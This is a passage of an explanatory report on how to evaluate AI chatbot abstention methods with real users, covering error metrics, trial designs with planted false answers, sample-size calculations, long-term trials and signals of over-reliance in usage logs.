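- *The error count.* It names the subject, the product and the date because the election figures varied so much between subjects and chatbots. A low count could reduce checking, as Dell'Acqua's results suggest. Neither Nahar and colleagues nor Wolczynski and colleagues gave participants a count, so their experiments can't show how people would combine one with the abstentions they see.
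- *Ask a pharmacist.* This names a person and a moment to ask, whereas the warning that failed to influence medical students only told them to check important information. But Denecke and Gabarron found mixed effects from disclaimers, some of which told people to consult a healthcare provider. Showing the sentence only with answers about combining medicines might keep people from tuning it out, but that is also untested.

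## How to test an abstention method with its users

To find out how a notice about an abstention method changes what people believe, a developer has to test the notice and the method together on people. Most tests leave users out and count only the system's errors.

### Measures without users

A risk–coverage curve shows how the remaining error rate changes with coverage. The tester ranks the draft answers by confidence and calculates the error rate if the system gives only the most confident one, then the top two, and so on. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it and by the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage. The area is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets as the error rate to expect if coverage were picked at random. Users of a product encounter one level of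 coverage, so the error rate at that level matters more to them than the area.

The area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to confident errors, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. If one of ten answers is false and it ranks first for confidence, the error rate is 100% when the system gives one answer, 50% when it gives two and 10% when it gives all ten. The average over all ten possible numbers of answers is 29%. If the false answer ranks second, the average drops to 19%, although the system is hardly any better. Traub and colleagues instead divide the false answers by all the questions asked, not just those answered, which gives averages of 10% and 9%. Their measure substantially changed the ranking of methods for scoring confidence on five of six datasets.

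Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were warranted. Abstention recall is the share of questions warranting abstention that the system declined to answer. Neither is enough alone, since a system that declines everything has perfect recall. In the formulas that Wen and colleagues collected, a false answer to an answerable question counts as a failure to abstain when calculating recall, but abstaining on the same question counts as a mistake when calculating precision. A developer who keeps the system's draft answers can avoid this inconsistency by treating an abstention as warranted whenever the draft was false.

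Penalised scores subtract points for false answers to discourage guessing. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a false one and 0 for an abstention. With τ at 0.85, one false answer cancels nearly six right ones. They trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to show, and compared it with a filter based on the model's own confidence. On one set of trivia questions, the component raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, which it hadn't been trained on, it beat the filter but scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

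None of these measures distinguishes false answers that users would spot from false answers that would convince them. For example, a system drafts 80 right answers and 20 false ones. Method A withholds 12 of the false answers, mostly obvious mistakes, and 8 right ones. Method B withholds 10 false answers, mostly convincing ones, and 10 right ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 80 | 80 |
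| False answers given | 8 | 10 |
| Remaining error rate | 10% | 12.5% |
| Abstention precision | 60% | 50% |
| Abstention recall | 60% | 50% |
| Right answers minus false ones | 64 | 60 |
| Acceptance rate of false answers | 75% | 50% |
| Accepted false answers per 100 questions asked | 6 | 5 |

Method A wins on every measure that ignores users, yet it leaves them with more false beliefs.

### Measures with users

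Five measures cover most of what is missing:

- **Acceptance rate of false answers:** as before, the share of them that users adopt.
- **Rejection rate of right answers:** the share of the right answers shown to users that they turn down. Without this measure, a notice that made people distrust everything would look like a success.
- **Checking rate:** the share of answers that users compare with a source, look up elsewhere or ask someone about.
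- **Belief gap:** the true remaining error rate minus the rate that users believe. The tester can ask, "Of 100 answers like these, how many do you think are wrong?"
- **Accepted false answers per 100 questions asked:** 100 × coverage × remaining error rate × acceptance rate of false answers. For method A, this is 100 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 6.

The last of these is the best single figure for comparing two methods because it reflects both the errors a method removes and how users treat the rest.

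The acceptance rate alone can be misleading. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who searches an AI's draft for an error. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes of searching on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600 minutes later. The worker does best to search for

5 ln(*q* / 0.0085) minutes,

where *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error. That is about 13 minutes if *q* is 12% and 10 minutes if it is 6%. Either way, 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error. The share of errors the worker misses therefore doubles, from 7% to 14%, although the worker has made no misjudgement. A tester who looked only at the acceptance rate would see growing carelessness. The belief gap would be zero, and accepted errors per 100 drafts would be the same as before.

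Lijo also recommends a blind audit, in which someone checks the finished work without knowing which group produced it. This finds both the mistakes people take from the system and those they make alone after it abstains. If abstention makes the work slower but more accurate, dividing the extra time by the number of errors avoided gives a break-even point. For instance, if abstention adds 2 minutes per question and prevents 4 errors per 100 questions, preventing each error takes 50 extra minutes, which is worthwhile only if an error would do more damage than losing that time.

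It is often hard to tell whether a user has adopted an answer. In a long conversation about a holiday, someone may keep one claim and drop another. This is one reason Ibrahim and colleagues think the older measures fail for chatbots. They suggest comparing the user's final text with the model's output at several levels, from words to paragraphs, and following up days or weeks later to check the outcome. A simpler option is to plant a known number of false claims and count how many remain in the user's final work.

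### A trial with five groups

A trial that could test the original worry needs five groups, to which researchers would assign people at random.

| Group | Questions the method answers | Questions the method declines |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | People work alone | People work alone |
| No abstention | Prepared answers | Draft answers, many of them false |
| Silent abstention | The same prepared answers | "I can't answer that" |
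| Explained abstention | The same prepared answers, after a notice about the method | "I can't answer that", with a reason |
| Answers only | The same prepared answers | An unrelated task instead |

The trial could then run as follows.

1. *Collect real errors.* The researchers run the system on questions from real users and keep the false answers that get past its abstention method. Nahar and colleagues instead had models write a true and a false answer to each question, then rotated the versions so that each question appeared with a true answer for some people and a false one for others. This prevents differences between questions from distorting the results. But as they acknowledge, constructed errors may differ from natural ones.
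2. *Plant the same errors everywhere.* All four AI groups see identical answers, true and false, to the questions that the method answers.
3. *Control the order.* For half of the people in the abstention groups, a planted error comes straight after an abstention, as it did for the man on warfarin. For the other half, it comes after several ordinary answers. The other groups see the questions in the same two orders.
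4. *Make checking possible and worthwhile.* People can search the web, and they earn money for right answers and lose it for wrong ones.
5. *Score answered and declined questions separately.* A system could cut accepted false answers by five per 100 questions and cause five extra mistakes on the questions it declines. A single total would hide both effects.
6. *Correct the record.* At the end, everyone learns which answers were false.

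On questions the AI declines, the group without AI shows how well people do unaided, which is only an assumption in a simulation. On questions the AI answers, this group shows how many people would have made the same mistake without it. If 30% of them give the planted false answer and 50% of people with the AI do, only the extra 20 points can be due to the AI. Asking everyone for an answer before showing the AI's would give similar information, but it could change how people respond to the advice.

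The answers-only group separates the effect on trust of seeing the system decline from that of seeing better answers. People in the no-abstention group see more false answers than the others, which may make them warier. The answers-only group sees the same answers the abstaining system gave, but never sees it decline. If people accepted, for example, 50% of the planted errors with no abstention, 55% in the answers-only group and 63% with silent abstention, better answers would account for 5 points of the rise and seeing the system decline for the other 8. If the explained group accepted 60%, the notice would have undone 3 of those 8 points.

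Researchers could also keep the answers fixed and vary what people believe about them. Lijo did this with an AI reviewer of business briefs that each had nine figures to check. When told that the AI drafting the briefs made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used a single model with costs spelled out in its prompt, so it isn't evidence about people, but the design would work with them.

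With prepared answers, people can't ask follow-up questions or rephrase a question the system declined. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, avoided this problem by instructing a live model to make specific false claims and defend them if challenged. The model's wording then varies between people, which makes the groups slightly less comparable.

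### How many people the trial needs

The main difficulty is that only false answers provide information about the acceptance of false answers. To detect a change in the acceptance rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

false answers. The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 50% to 60%, *n* is about 385. If 5% of the system's answers are false, each group has to see about 7,700 answers to encounter that many.

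This assumes that every response is independent. In practice, someone who accepts one false answer is likelier to accept the next, so ten responses from one person are less informative than ten from different people. The usual correction multiplies *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of false answers each person sees and ρ is the correlation between one person's responses. The table assumes that ρ is 0.2 and that each person sees 20 answers.

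| Share of answers that are false | False answers each person sees | Answers needed per group, uncorrected | People needed per group, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 770 | 108 |
| 20% | 4 | 1,925 | 154 |
| 5% | 1 | 7,700 | 385 |
| 1% | 0 or 1 | 38,500 | 1,925 |

Raising the share of false answers from 5% to 50% cuts the uncorrected number of answers needed by 90%, but the number of people needed by only 72%. Even the trial with 5% false answers is affordable online. Nahar and colleagues paid each participant $2.94 to judge 18 responses, which took about 17 minutes. At that rate, five groups of 385 people would cost roughly $5,700 before the recruitment platform's fees.

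The cost becomes a problem when the users are specialists, because their time is expensive and they may accept few false answers. These careful users are also the ones for whom abstention could backfire. In the earlier break-even example, a rise in acceptance from 10% to 14% roughly cancelled the benefit of abstention. Detecting that rise takes about 1,030 false answers per group, which means more than 20,000 answers per group at an error rate of 5%.

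Comparing different kinds of user requires even more false answers. Testing whether the effect is 10 points larger for experts than for novices takes about four times as many as detecting a 10-point effect overall, even if the groups contain equal numbers of experts and novices.

### Planting more errors changes behaviour

Researchers can make a trial smaller by planting more errors, but this removes the rarity that may cause complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more failures when automation was less reliable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* states that untrained people in laboratory searches can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the main effect of rarity as a shift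 in judgement. People become less willing to report a target and quicker to decide that there is none.

A field experiment shows that planted test items can shift how people judge the other items. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied 290 users of an app on which people compete to label medical images, in this case by spotting cancerous white blood cells. Two thirds of the images were ordinary work, and 20% of these showed a cancerous cell. The rest were test images on which users received feedback, and the researchers set the share showing cancerous cells at either 20% or 50%. When the share was 20%, users missed more than a third of the cancerous cells in their ordinary work. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms on the same ordinary work.

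A trial in which half of the answers are false could make people reject more answers, both true and false, than they would in everyday use. The comparison between groups might still be fair, unless abstention affects people by making them complacent. In that case, frequent errors could keep every group alert and hide the effect.

The distortion may be smaller in a trial without feedback, because people can react only to the errors they notice, but it can still occur. Epping and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which students sorted the same kind of images without feedback but knew how many were cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those.

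There are three partial ways around the dilemma. The one that requires the least data is to measure checking, because people can check any answer, true or false. Detecting a fall in the checking rate from 50% to 40% takes about 385 answers per group instead of 7,700. However, the correction for repeated measures will be larger, because checking seems to be a fairly stable habit. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the assistant Theta, most people either never clicked a source or did so at every opportunity. Checking is also only part of the outcome, since people can check a wrong answer and still accept it.

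Another way is to show people a long run of right answers and then a single false one. This keeps errors rare but yields only one useful response per person. A third way is to assign people at random to different error rates, such as 5%, 20% and 50%. If abstention has about the same effect at all three rates, the cheaper trials with frequent errors are probably trustworthy, but not if the effect shrinks as errors become more common.

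### Trials that last for weeks

People may need weeks to form expectations about a system, but most studies end within about an hour. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers measure reliance and trust immediately after people use the AI. It cites a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections.

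Some evidence suggests that behaviour changes too. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed the truth of news items with an AI over several weeks. Passive agreement in their conversations rose from 23.0% to 28.5% by the fourth week. Whether this was over-reliance depends on how often the AI was right. Researchers testing an abstention method could settle this by planting comparable false answers in the first and last weeks.

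*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) shows that a long trial is feasible. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to one of three AIs or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The study did not test abstention, but its scale would suit a trial that did. With four equal groups, ten answers per session and an error rate of 5%, each person would see six false answers and each group 2,100. After the correction for repeated measures, that equals 1,050 independent responses, just enough to detect a rise in acceptance from 10% to 14% if nobody drops out.

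Two precautions matter more in a long trial than in a short one. The developer has to keep the same version of the model throughout, since an update could change both its errors and its abstentions. The trial should also end with a session without the AI, to see whether people have become worse at answering or checking on their own.

### Signs of over-reliance in usage logs

Logs can cover far more people than a trial, but they rarely record which answers were false. Researchers have therefore looked for behaviour that tends to accompany over-reliance. Liu and colleagues did this in the study mentioned earlier, which exposed 77 people to seeded misinformation. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, while software recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. The researchers grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60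 seconds long, and compared them with how much of the false information each person had used.

| People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Copied and pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied 1 to 3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text | Trip |
| – | Read the task closely at the start | Article and trip |
| Went back to the chatbot for every item | Read its answer first, then worked alone | Ranking |
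| Moved quickly over the page and pasted long passages | Edited particular words | Article |
| Hesitated, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | – | Ranking |

No sign appeared in all three tasks, and the one about hesitation is based on a group of nine people. Among other conditions, the researchers kept a pattern only if over-reliance scores in new data didn't differ significantly from those in the original data. In small groups, even a large difference can be statistically insignificant, so meeting this condition is weak evidence that a pattern is reliable. The signs are also ambiguous. Copying a paragraph unedited is sensible if the paragraph is right, and the log can't show whether the user has read the leaflet or phoned a pharmacist.

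Logs are better suited to measuring changes in users' behavior. A developer could switch on an abstention method for a random half of its users and compare how often the two groups open sources, ask follow-up questions or challenge an answer. The logs would also show how often people rephrase a declined question until they get an answer. To estimate how many wrong answers users accept, the developer would still need experts to grade a sample of the answers and would need to ask some users what they did with them.

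### What developers report

No developer appears to publish how often its users accept false answers, with or without abstention. The nearest published figures are in Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, which measures how people behave in conversations with Claude. According to The Decoder, it covers nearly 10,000 anonymised conversations from January 2026, and in 12.3% of them Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a piece of code. Users in those conversations gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

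Polished output may discourage checking, but Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* cautions that the data are correlational, and people may test code by running it outside the conversation. The published comparison concerns artifacts, not abstention, and doesn't show whether the unchecked answers were wrong. Still, a company that can measure fact-checking in 10,000 conversations could compare the fact-checking rate before and after changing its abstention method.
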